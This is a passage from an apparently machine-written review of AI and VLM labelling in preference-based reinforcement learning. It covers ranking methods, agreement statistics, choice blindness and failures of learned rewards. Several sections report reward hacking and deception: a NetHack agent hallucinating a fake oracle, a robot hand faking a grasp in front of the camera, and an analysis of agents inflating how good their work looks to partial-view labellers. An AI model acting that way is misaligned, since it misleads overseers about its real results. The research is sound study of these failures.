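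Removing these edits, or keeping them without the extra loss terms, clearly reduced final performance on the two tasks tested. The edits supply information that ordinary comparisons lack, but they depend on the model correctly identifying why one run is better.

Overall, PRIMT did better than the other AI-labelled methods in simulation and came close to a method that used a scripted labeller, which it beat on two of eight tasks. Only PRIMT had the added trajectories, so this does not mean that its labels were better than the scripted ones. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut the cost by 94% and performance by 16% to 26%.

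### Ranking several images at once

A VLM can also rank several images in one reply. Katkuri and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, to rank three, four or five images by progress towards a goal. They fitted the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. For images with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

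e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

Alternatively, the program can split each ranking into pairs (six for a ranking of four images) and fit them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows the success rates after training on three Meta-World tasks, averaged over five runs. The oracle is a reference method that does not use the VLM.

| Method | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
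|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two calls each (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings split into pairs, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings split into pairs, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings split into pairs, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% |
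| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The results varied widely between runs, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, fitting whole rankings did not differ significantly from splitting them into pairs. Rankings were not clearly better than single pairs either. Each call with four images gave six times as many comparisons, but the success rate was slightly lower on the drawer task and only somewhat higher on the other two.

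On the door task, the oracle always succeeded, while no method with VLM labels exceeded a 54% success rate. This suggests that label quality mattered more than label format. The separate analysis in RL-VLM-F had no clear benefit over asking for the label directly, although it doubled the calls per run from 728 to 1,456.

Katkuri and colleagues also tried asking for only one ranking of three images per training round, which took 182 calls. With Plackett-Luce, the average success rate on the drawer task fell from 74% to 49%. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%, so training was much less reliable with fewer calls.

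These results also depended on choosing tasks whose completion is easy to see, moving the camera closer to the object and making the robot transparent so that it would not block the view. The VLMs the researchers tried still struggled with scenes that involved grasping. In an early test, labels from Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters produced no successful policy for reaching a target. Müller and Kudenko got useful guidance from the same model in the kitchen tasks, but they used its labels to learn a potential and kept a separate task reward.

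### What the prompt asks for

Even a labeller that interprets trajectories and reasons correctly needs a criterion for which one is better, and this is harder to specify when a task has several aims. Zhao and colleagues trained a controller for the traffic lights at a simulated junction to let more vehicles through and reduce carbon emissions. A program turned each traffic situation into text listing the current lights, the density of vehicles and the queues in each lane, the number of vehicles that had just passed, and the carbon emitted.

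The researchers prompted GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, with the goal of reducing emissions while losing little or no throughput. The model first judged each of two trajectory segments on both aims and on the overall goal, then compared the segments. The controller trained using these comparisons did better than controllers trained on either aim alone. Its throughput was similar to that of a controller trained on a weighted sum of the two aims, but it emitted about 65 grams of carbon per second, compared with 60. To find the weights for that sum, the researchers had to train and compare controllers with nine settings.

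They report that each run used about 20,000 labels and 1 to 2 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), which cost $0.10 to $0.20. That is only 50 to 100 tokens per label, fewer than in their sample description of a single traffic situation, so the true cost was probably higher. It would still be far cheaper than paying people for 20,000 labels.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed only the instructions about which direction should have priority. With equal priority, the two directions had almost equal throughput. When they asked the model to prioritize north-south traffic because of buses, the north-south share rose to 58%. When they asked it to ensure high north-south throughput because of possible emergency vehicles, the share rose to 77%. A designer can therefore adjust the trade-off by rewording the prompt, but has to run the training to find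 out how much a given wording changes it.

Adding instructions to Motif's prompt also changed the agent's behaviour. Compared with a prompt that contained no information about NetHack, one extra sentence about gold led the agent to collect 106% more of it, and a sentence about combat led to 150% more kills. A sentence about going deeper into the dungeon led to only 17% more descents.

Small changes in wording can also have unintended effects. In one NetHack task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. An agent trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations and then wait until another monster looked like the oracle, which passed the game's success check. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not learn to do this.

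Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the labelling prompt without substantially changing its meaning, and an agent trained on the new labels learned to go down and find the real oracle. The success check still had the same flaw, but only the labels from the original prompt led the agent to exploit it. When the goal was to maximise the game score, the same rewording made no significant difference, so a prompt that seems robust on one task may not be on another.

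## How do human and AI labels compare?

Researchers usually judge an AI labeller by how often its labels match reference labels. This is quick to measure, but the result depends on the reference, and training on labels that match people's well doesn't necessarily produce a good agent.

### What counts as a correct label?

The reference labels may come from a known reward function, an expert or a majority of raters, and these sources can give different answers. Suppose a robot puts an object in a basket in two runs, but in one it misses the object at first and has to try again. A script that rewards success would label the pair a tie, while most people would prefer the run without the miss. In the delivery game, the control groups' answers matched partial return only 49% to 60% of the time. If those answers had been the reference, a labeller that computed every partial return correctly would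 have seemed little better than chance.

People also disagree with each other. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset, and their choices matched the dataset's human labels 56.1% of the time. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their own raters 63% of the time. Even a careful labeller will have low accuracy when measured against labels like these.

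Some agreement also happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two labellers agree on 90% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If both labellers choose the second clip 90% of the time, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs by chance, so the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

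Kappa also doesn't correct for the inflated accuracy of raters who are scored against a majority vote that includes their own. If three raters each toss a coin to choose between two clips, all three agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise one of them is outvoted. Each rater matches the majority 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an outside rater who also tosses a coin.

### Judging videos of robots

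*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan et al., 2026) tested whether VLMs judge robot videos as people do. The goal was to rank six robot policies, not to train one. Three people chose the better run in each of 200 pairs of videos, and the majority's choice served as the reference. Eight VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters did the same task. Each described the progress, smoothness, continuity and visible contact with objects in both videos, then compared the descriptions. Ties were not allowed.

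On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks, the VLMs agreed with the majority on 78% to 87% of pairs, averaging 82.9%. On videos from a simulator built to match a real two-armed robot, they agreed on 88.5% to 93%. The paper gives the average for these videos as 91.9%, but its eight figures average 90.9%. If chance agreement is 50%, averages of 82.9% and 90.9% correspond to kappas of about 0.66 and 0.82.

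The higher figure is probably due to easier pairs. On the real robot, three of the policies succeeded in 54% to 66% of attempts and the other three in 2% to 7%, so the difference was obvious in many pairs of videos. AI labels were also more accurate for clearly different runs in the PRIMT experiments by Wang and colleagues and in the DAPPER experiments. A single accuracy figure for a VLM is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the pairs.

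The VLMs also ranked the six policies well, with an average rank correlation of 0.957 with real success rates on the videos matched to the real robot, where 1 means identical rankings. Each ranking used between 500 and 2,000 comparisons for every pair of policies, enough for random mistakes to average out. Scoring many different behaviours, as a reward model must, is harder than ranking six policies.

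Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparisons of these robot videos in reverse order. The VLMs chose the same video in 91.5% of cases, and when two videos were nearly tied, they tended to favour the one shown first. A VLM that changes its answer is right in only one of the two orders, so the 8.5% of pairs with changed answers account for about 4 points of lost accuracy, close to half of the VLMs' disagreement with people. If these rates also hold for the pairs that people judged, asking in both orders and dropping contradictory answers would raise agreement to about 95%.

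### Scoring instructions to a robot

In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to give short instructions to a robot that pushes blocks around a table. A second VLM judged each instruction by comparing it with an expert's. It scored the instruction 1 if the two meant the same, 0.5 if they differed only in an adverb such as "slightly", 0.25 if they differed but would have the same result in that scene, and 0 otherwise. To check the judge, three people and three VLMs scored the same 100 answers.

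| Compared with the human majority | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people (average of three) | 94.7% | 0.911 | 0.975 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 0.880 | 0.985 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91% | 0.842 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90% | 0.837 | 0.984 |

People seem to match the majority score more often than the AI does, but each person's score helped to decide the majority. Their 94.7% agreement means that 16 of their 300 scores differed from the majority. If every answer had a majority score, all three people agreed on 84 answers and two of the three agreed on the other 16. Two of them chosen at random would then agree on about 89 of the 100 answers (84 + 16/3).

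By the same method, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, would agree with a randomly chosen person on 88% to 92% of the answers, depending on whether its seven mismatches fell on answers that the people also disagreed about. The test therefore doesn't show that people were more consistent than the best model. It is also too small to rank the models, since a rate near 90% on 100 answers has a standard error of about 3 points.

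All ten of Qwen's mismatches were between scores of 0 and 0.25, where the judge has to work out what an instruction would do in the scene. Wu and colleagues consider these cases ambiguous for people too. Qwen's only clear failure was sometimes confusing the red pentagon with the red moon. Qwen matched the majority less often than individual people did, but its scores correlated slightly better with the majority's because its errors were small.

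The study is weaker evidence about labelling trajectories because the models scored single written instructions, and they only had to compare two sentences to give one of the top two scores.

### Which labels train better models?

Labels that agree more often with a reference are not always better for training. Ovis2's labels were inaccurate but still sped up learning on the button task. In the corridor example, a more accurate labeller kept the agent from reaching the goal because its mistakes followed a pattern.

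A direct test would have people and an AI model label the same pairs of trajectories, train agents on each set of labels and compare the agents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment with text. Either people or language models decided which comparisons from an unverified pool to add to the training data of a reward model for chatbot answers. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people decided and by 0.1 points, which may be noise, when language models did.

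However, these people could use search engines and advanced language models, and they had to check facts online and have code run before deciding. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied how much help the labellers received.

| What the human labellers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
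| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of labels came from a different subset of the data, and the choice of subset alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The gains from unaided people and from language models are therefore both too small to distinguish from noise. The experiment is good evidence that careful checking helps, but not that human judgement helps on its own. It also tested reward models only on text benchmarks, so it doesn't show how agents trained on human or AI labels of trajectories would behave.

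### Different kinds of mistake

People overlook details, lose concentration and answer the same question differently at different times. Such mistakes may explain why human labels were less useful than scripted ones in some of the 2017 experiments. Some behaviour is also hard to judge by eye. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written rewards, left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because people could not tell from the videos whether it had obeyed. An AI labeller with access to the commands and the robot's velocity would have the information needed to judge this.

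AI labellers don't get tired, but they can make the same mistake thousands of times, for example by favouring the option in one position or misreading a scene. Human errors are more likely to differ between raters, so a second person is more likely to correct an error than a second copy of the same AI model is.

The language model in the traffic study gave no preference for nearly half of the pairs, and the DAPPER experiments suggest that this share depends on which pairs are compared. Some methods, such as *RL-VLM-F* (2024), discard pairs with no preference. R2S-Eval forces a choice, which allows more position bias when the videos are similar.

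### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and most did not notice when the experimenters handed them one they had not chosen. Wu tested whether this also happens when people label AI answers.

Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For ten pairs, the next page showed one answer, described it as the participant's choice and asked why they had chosen it. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

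Participants may have noticed more swaps than were counted, because a swap counted as detected only if the participant mentioned it in the written reason. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or afterwards.

Wu also tested 15 language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, on 200 pairs of answers. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, the experimenter calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. This test was easier than the one for people, because the models still had both answers and their own explanation in their context.

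The models then repeated the test without first giving an explanation. Only four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false choice, and six still rejected it almost every time. Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning made blindness rise from near zero to over 50%, which is what happened to DeepSeek-R1 (from 1.5% to 51.7%).

Pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better, the 13 models that received this test in the intended form gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. An AI labeller's answers may therefore be unreliable if the prompt hints at which answer the designer wants.

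A normal labelling program records the choice and never swaps it, so the failure to notice swaps in these experiments doesn't mean that recorded labels are wrong. The experiments do suggest that a stated reason is weak evidence for a choice, since both people and models can justify a choice they never made. This matters for methods that also train the reward model on labellers' reasons.

Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm a reward model for text. With 10% of the training labels flipped at random, a small model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank faster. That gap halved at about 16% wrong labels for the small model and about 33% for a larger one.

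Wu concludes that accuracy checks can miss serious damage. But random labelling mistakes shrink score gaps without reversing them, so smaller gaps alone don't show that the rankings are worse. The model learned almost nothing useful when the labels were flipped for the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did little damage. People and AI models both struggle most with close pairs, so tests with random errors may underestimate the harm from real ones.

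### A study without human feedback

Replacing human raters with an AI model became popular through work on text. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 2023) used a language model in their place on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied the idea to a simulated car on a busy four-lane motorway. They report that biased human feedback ruins training and that using a language model avoids the problem.

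This study simulated human feedback instead of collecting it from people, using three sets of written rules to represent an ideal, an aggressive and a conservative person. The rules scored single steps instead of comparing trajectories, and the program added the scores to the task reward. For the AI feedback, a small Mistral model rated whether each action was effective and whether its reward was appropriate.

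| Source of feedback | Average reward per episode | Average steps before the episode ended (maximum 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rules | 28.472 | 40 |
| Aggressive rules | 9.006 | 10.2 |
| Conservative rules | 7.039 | 8.2 |
| Language model | 28.472 | 40 |
| Aggressive rules corrected by the language model | 28.472 | 40 |

The "conservative" rules penalised staying in the same lane, rewarded two or three lane changes, and rewarded speeding up when a collision was possible, so they were not cautious. An agent that follows such rules will crash, but that is little evidence of what happens when a real person prefers careful driving.

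The identical scores are another reason for doubt, because separate training runs rarely agree so closely. Three kinds of feedback gave the same average reward to three decimal places, and the language model also matched the ideal rules exactly in two harder scenarios. The agents may all have learned the same simple behaviour, such as staying in one lane, regardless of the feedback. The comparison didn't include an agent trained on the task reward alone, so it's unclear whether the language model's feedback helped.

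The study therefore shows that bad rules can spoil training. It isn't evidence that language models are less biased than people.

### What labels cost

Singh and colleagues say researchers have turned to VLMs because human labels are expensive. Human labels for an Atari game cost about 0.7 cents each at the American minimum wage, while the language model's labels in the traffic study cost about 0.01 cents each, even if the true cost was ten times the reported one. A person taking four seconds per pair would need 22 hours to produce the traffic study's 20,000 labels.

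How much time an AI labeller saves depends on the number of labels. A person can make the 50 comparisons for PEBBLE's backflip in a few minutes, so an AI labeller would have saved almost no time. Ranking six policies, as R2S-Eval did, can take 30,000 comparisons, which is impractical for people.

AI labels can also require a lot of preparation. For R2S-Eval, people collected 3,525 runs by controlling a robot remotely, and the researchers built a matching simulator. The researchers left this one-time work out of their estimate of the effort saved. Checking an AI labeller also takes human time. In their study, three people each judged 200 pairs, for a total of 600 answers.

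### Whose preferences does an AI label represent?

A human label reflects the judgment of the person who gave it, who may be a contractor, a volunteer or one of the researchers. An AI label reflects both the criteria the designer chose and the model's training, which influences how the model interprets those criteria and what it prefers when they leave the choice open. In R³, the researchers wrote the rubric that the judge applied. In R2S-Eval, people and VLMs followed the same evaluation procedure, so their agreement shows that VLMs can apply given criteria much as people do, but not that people would have chosen those criteria themselves.

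Measuring label accuracy against the majority choice also hides disagreement among people. In the earlier example, where people split 60–40 between a fast gait and a steady one, an AI labeller that always picks the fast gait is 100% accurate. A reward model trained on people's votes would give the two gaits similar scores. With the AI labels, nothing in the data limits the gap between the scores, and the reward model is trained as if everyone preferred the fast gait. Asking the same AI labeller 100 times wouldn't reveal the minority, because it would pick the fast gait every time.

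A designer could ask an AI model to answer on behalf of different groups, but would need labels from people in those groups to check the answers. Without them, it is safest to treat an AI label as the model's interpretation of the designer's instructions.

### Combining people and AI models

People can also label a small part of the data and use those labels to guide an AI model in labelling the rest. Liu and colleagues did this with 40 million pairs of chatbot answers. Over eight rounds, people carefully labelled a small set of pairs, and a program picked out those that the current reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. For each of these, the program retrieved similar unlabelled pairs and sent them to a group of language models to label. The prompt included examples that people had labelled, so the models could follow human judgements on related questions.

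The number of retrieved pairs depended on the probability p that the reward model gave to the human choice. If p was 0.5 or less, the program retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is three pairs at p = 0.7 and one at p = 0.9. The language models therefore mainly labelled pairs similar to those where the reward model gave the human choice a low probability.

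Adding human examples to the prompt raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points compared with plain AI labelling. Human labels gave a larger gain, but adding the examples took little extra work. The program later filtered the remaining pairs automatically and kept 26 million in total. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs had not improved the starting model, so more labels did not make up for lower quality.

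In ICPL, by contrast, the AI model writes reward functions as code, and a person judges the behaviour they produce. Given a task description and the simulator's code, GPT-4 writes six reward functions. The program trains an agent with each one, and a person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then writes six new reward functions, using these choices and records of how the earlier rewards changed during training.

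Each of ICPL's five rounds takes nine comparisons, five to pick the best of six videos and four to pick the worst of the rest. Choosing between the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. With a script making the choices, ICPL matched or beat PEBBLE and two similar methods on all nine simulated tasks, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons. However, only ICPL had access to the simulator's code. Much of its lead also came from GPT-4's first attempts, since GPT-4 already beat the other methods on most tasks when it wrote the same number of reward functions without any feedback.

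Comparing ICPL with this version without feedback shows the value of the choices more clearly. Yu and colleagues made this comparison on five tasks, with one volunteer per task or a script making the choices.

| Task | Gain with a script's choices | Gain with a person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a quadcopter | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Running on four legs (Ant) | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Running on two legs (Humanoid) | 11.1% | 1.0% |
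| Turning an object with one robot hand (Shadow) | 39.6% | 13.3% |
| Turning an object with another robot hand (Allegro) | 4.8% | 1.1% |

The average gain was 27.4% with labels from the script and 18.0% with labels from people, although the paper reports 18.4% for people. Without the quadcopter, the averages fall to 21% and 9%. Each result is the best of several runs, and the scores varied widely, so the gains of about 1% could easily be due to chance.

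The script also had an advantage that scripted labellers usually have, which is that it chose by the same task score the researchers used to evaluate the agents. The experiments with people used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, which makes the two columns harder to compare.

People's choices matter most when there is no score to calculate. Yu and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid to jump like a person. With early reward functions, the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. After several rounds of choices by volunteers, it bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Other volunteers clearly preferred these jumps to those trained without feedback.

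## What goes wrong when an agent optimises the learned reward?

Researchers usually check a reward model by counting how many labels it predicts correctly on held-back pairs, which resemble the pairs it was trained on. But the agent searches for whatever behaviour has the highest learned reward, and the labelled data may hardly cover that behaviour. An agent trained on a reward model can therefore behave badly even if the model predicts nearly all the held-back labels.

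### Why a small error can be enough

Suppose the labelled segments in the corridor come from a skilled agent, so only one in 1,000 steps is a move left from cell 3. Every move has a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives 5 to the move left from cell 3 and is correct on the rest. Its average error over the labelled steps is 6/1,000 = 0.006. But a round trip between cells 2 and 3 has a learned reward of −1 + 5 = 4, so an agent that maximises the learned reward goes back and forth forever. The faulty move then makes up half of the agent's steps, and the average error over those steps is 3, or 500 times the average over the labelled steps.

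*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can fit its training data closely while the policy trained on it still has high regret. Regret here is the return that the policy loses compared with the best one.

If every possible step makes up at least a share d of the data, an average error of ε limits the error on any single step to ε/d. In the corridor, the agent gains from the round trip only if the errors on its two moves add up to more than 2. With d = 0.001, an average error below 0.002 rules out that gain. A small enough error is safe for a given dataset that includes every possible step, but no fixed error is small enough for every such dataset, because the faulty step can always be rarer. If a step never appears in the data, its error has no limit.

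A reward model can predict less well on the optimised policy's behaviour than on its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this difference the reward-model generalization gap. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy alone may not predict the damage that optimising its reward does to a language model.

### Failures that look like progress

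Training can also amplify a mistake the agent already makes. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a general reward model that scores video frames against a written instruction. The robot sometimes opened the upper drawer instead. The table shows how often this happened before and after training, with a control that used the simulator's own measure of whether the task was complete.

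| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. The effect also appeared on a real robot, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for the control.

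Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check. It scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time.

A standard result explains why both outcomes became more common. If training maximises reward but penalises departures from the original policy, the best policy multiplies each run's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the run's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. If every run had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, while low-scoring failures would become less common.

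Luo and colleagues turned this into a test to run before training. They let the untrained policy act, label the outcomes and check whether a given kind of failure scores above the runs it could replace. The test was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In a stacking task, it flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated such runs in the other two. The test needs at most a few hundred runs, compared with 5,040 for training, but it only covers failures that someone has thought to label and that the untrained policy already produces.

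They also found a repair that needs no labels. After each simulated run, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place and renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. With this change, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer runs by only 2. The repair works only when training happens in a simulator.

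### Causal confusion

A reward model is causally confused when it rewards a feature that merely accompanied the preferred segments. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each task, they took 324 trajectories from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action, and a scripted labeller compared every pair, giving 52,326 labels.

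| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching a person's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave these poor policies higher returns than they gave the policies trained on the true reward, so the problem was errors in the learned rewards rather than a failure to optimise them.

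In the feeding task, almost every trajectory approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10, one at the mouth 0, and one 10 cm behind it +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, and the arm folded up and spun far faster than in any labelled trajectory.

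More data did not solve the problem. In the reaching task, going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, while the agent's true return fell from −13 to −43. The success rate rose, but only from 4% to 10%. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot with reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

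A reward model can also fail because it lacks an input. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing input was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. These experiments used small networks and are several years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. However, larger networks did not reliably help.

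Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid worlds that deliberately contain false clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop, calm water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

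One method picks informative trajectories and sorts each into a complete ranking. Placing a new trajectory in a ranking of 100 takes about seven answers, and the program can then infer how it compares with all the others. With the same number of questions, this method gave an average return of 17.7 in a world with lava, compared with 8.7 for ordinary comparisons. Choosing pairs by information gain without the ranking was often no better than the ordinary method. The evidence is modest, with five runs per task. One wrong answer can also misplace a trajectory and so produce many wrong comparisons.

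### Asking for reasons

A label doesn't record why the labeller preferred a segment. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people explain their choices in writing. GPT-4 then identifies which features from a list, such as speed and distance from people, the person praised or criticised. If someone liked that the robot kept its distance, the program finds the part of the preferred segment where the robot was farthest from people. Two extra terms in the loss are meant to raise the reward there and lower it where the person was critical.

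Forty people each judged 20 pairs of clips of a robot moving among pedestrians. The agent trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the agent trained without them. GPT-4 identified the features correctly 86% of the time, but in about 12% of cases it reported one that the person had not mentioned. The designer still has to list the features in advance. The study included no deliberate false clue, so it shows that explanations add useful information but does not show that they prevent causal confusion.

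*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called ReCouPLe, which needs no list of features. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube was always red in some tasks, such as picking up, and always blue in others, such as placing. The test swapped the colours.

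ReCouPLe represents a trajectory as a list of numbers, φ. A fixed language model turns the task description into a second list, θ, and the reason ("the cube is larger") into a third, ψ. The reward is the dot product φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder, which also splits the reward in two. It fits the labels using only the first part of the reward and penalises the squared difference between the two trajectories' remainders. A further term keeps the first part from making up the whole reward.

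For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the network represents picking up a large red cube as (0.5, 1) and a small blue one as (0, 0). Their rewards are 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and 0, so an ordinary fit predicts the label well. If the colours are swapped, the large blue cube is (0.5, 0), with a reward of 0.4, and the small red one is (0, 1), with a reward of 0.6, so the wrong cube gets the higher reward. ReCouPLe would have fitted the original label using only the 0.4 and added a penalty of 0.6² = 0.36, which pushes the network to base the reward on the first number and not the second.

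A reason is not enough by itself, because the network could still encode redness in the direction of ψ. Tasks with opposite colours share the same reason, which rules this out. The table shows accuracy on picking up a cube after swapping the colours.

| Method | Two tasks, direct readings of the state | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the picking task only | 54% | 17% | 17% |
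| Labels from all tasks, no reasons | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons fitted as a second score | 62% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe | 82% | 71% | 96% |

An accuracy of 17% means the reward model usually followed the colour. ReCouPLe still reached 78% accuracy in the first setting when only a quarter of the labels came with reasons. The gain was smaller in a test with varied reasons and an unfamiliar task, where accuracy rose from 55% to 66%.

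A program wrote all of these reasons from the true reward, so they were accurate. People's reasons may be less reliable, because participants in the choice-blindness experiments readily justified choices they had not made.

### When the labeller sees too little

A labeller's reasons for preferring one trajectory can't help with something the labeller never saw. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Adding thick white lines to the scene solved this by making depth easier to judge.

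*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses the case where the labeller sees only an observation of each trajectory. In its model, the labeller forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced the observation, and judges by the average return under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard training then maximises how good trajectories look to the labeller.

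Suppose a successful grasp is worth 10, a failed or faked one is worth 0, and a real attempt succeeds 60% of the time. A fake always looks successful on camera. If the labeller believes the camera, a real attempt appears to be worth 6 on average and a fake appears to be worth 10, so the agent learns to fake. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than a reference policy and the labeller overestimates its return by more than the reference policy's.

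The opposite mistake is overjustification, where the agent accepts a lower true return so that the labeller underestimates that return less. Suppose an agent installs software, which is worth 10 to the user, and the log is empty if the installation works. A long log would prove success but make the result worth 3 less to the user. If the labeller thinks an empty log means success only 10% of the time, the installation looks worth 1 with an empty log and 7 with a long one. The agent therefore learns to write the long log, although the true return is higher without it.

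Lang and colleagues assume that each state always produces the same observation. They prove that a policy that appears optimal but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is optimal but doesn't appear to be.

An algorithm that knew the labeller's beliefs could correct for some of this, but not in every case. If the labeller thinks an apparent grasp is real half the time, the labels determine only the average value of real and fake grasps. Assigning 10 to real grasps and 0 to fake ones gives the same average as assigning 0 to real grasps and 10 to fake ones, but the second assignment makes faking optimal.

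In four small tests with simulated labellers, accounting for the labellers' beliefs led to the best policy in three cases where standard training had failed. The authors attribute one of these successes to luck, because the labels had left the reward ambiguous. With real people, a designer would also have to find out what each labeller believes about the parts they can't see. Showing labellers more, as OpenAI did, is simpler if someone knows what is missing from their view. A designer could also pay for full inspection of some trajectories and use cheaper, partial views for the rest.

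### Fresh labels and uncertainty penalties

The obvious response to distribution shift is to label the agent's latest behaviour. In the corridor, a few labels on segments where the agent goes back and forth would expose the faulty reward. In the 2017 experiments, collecting labels throughout training prevented failures such as the endless rallies in Pong.

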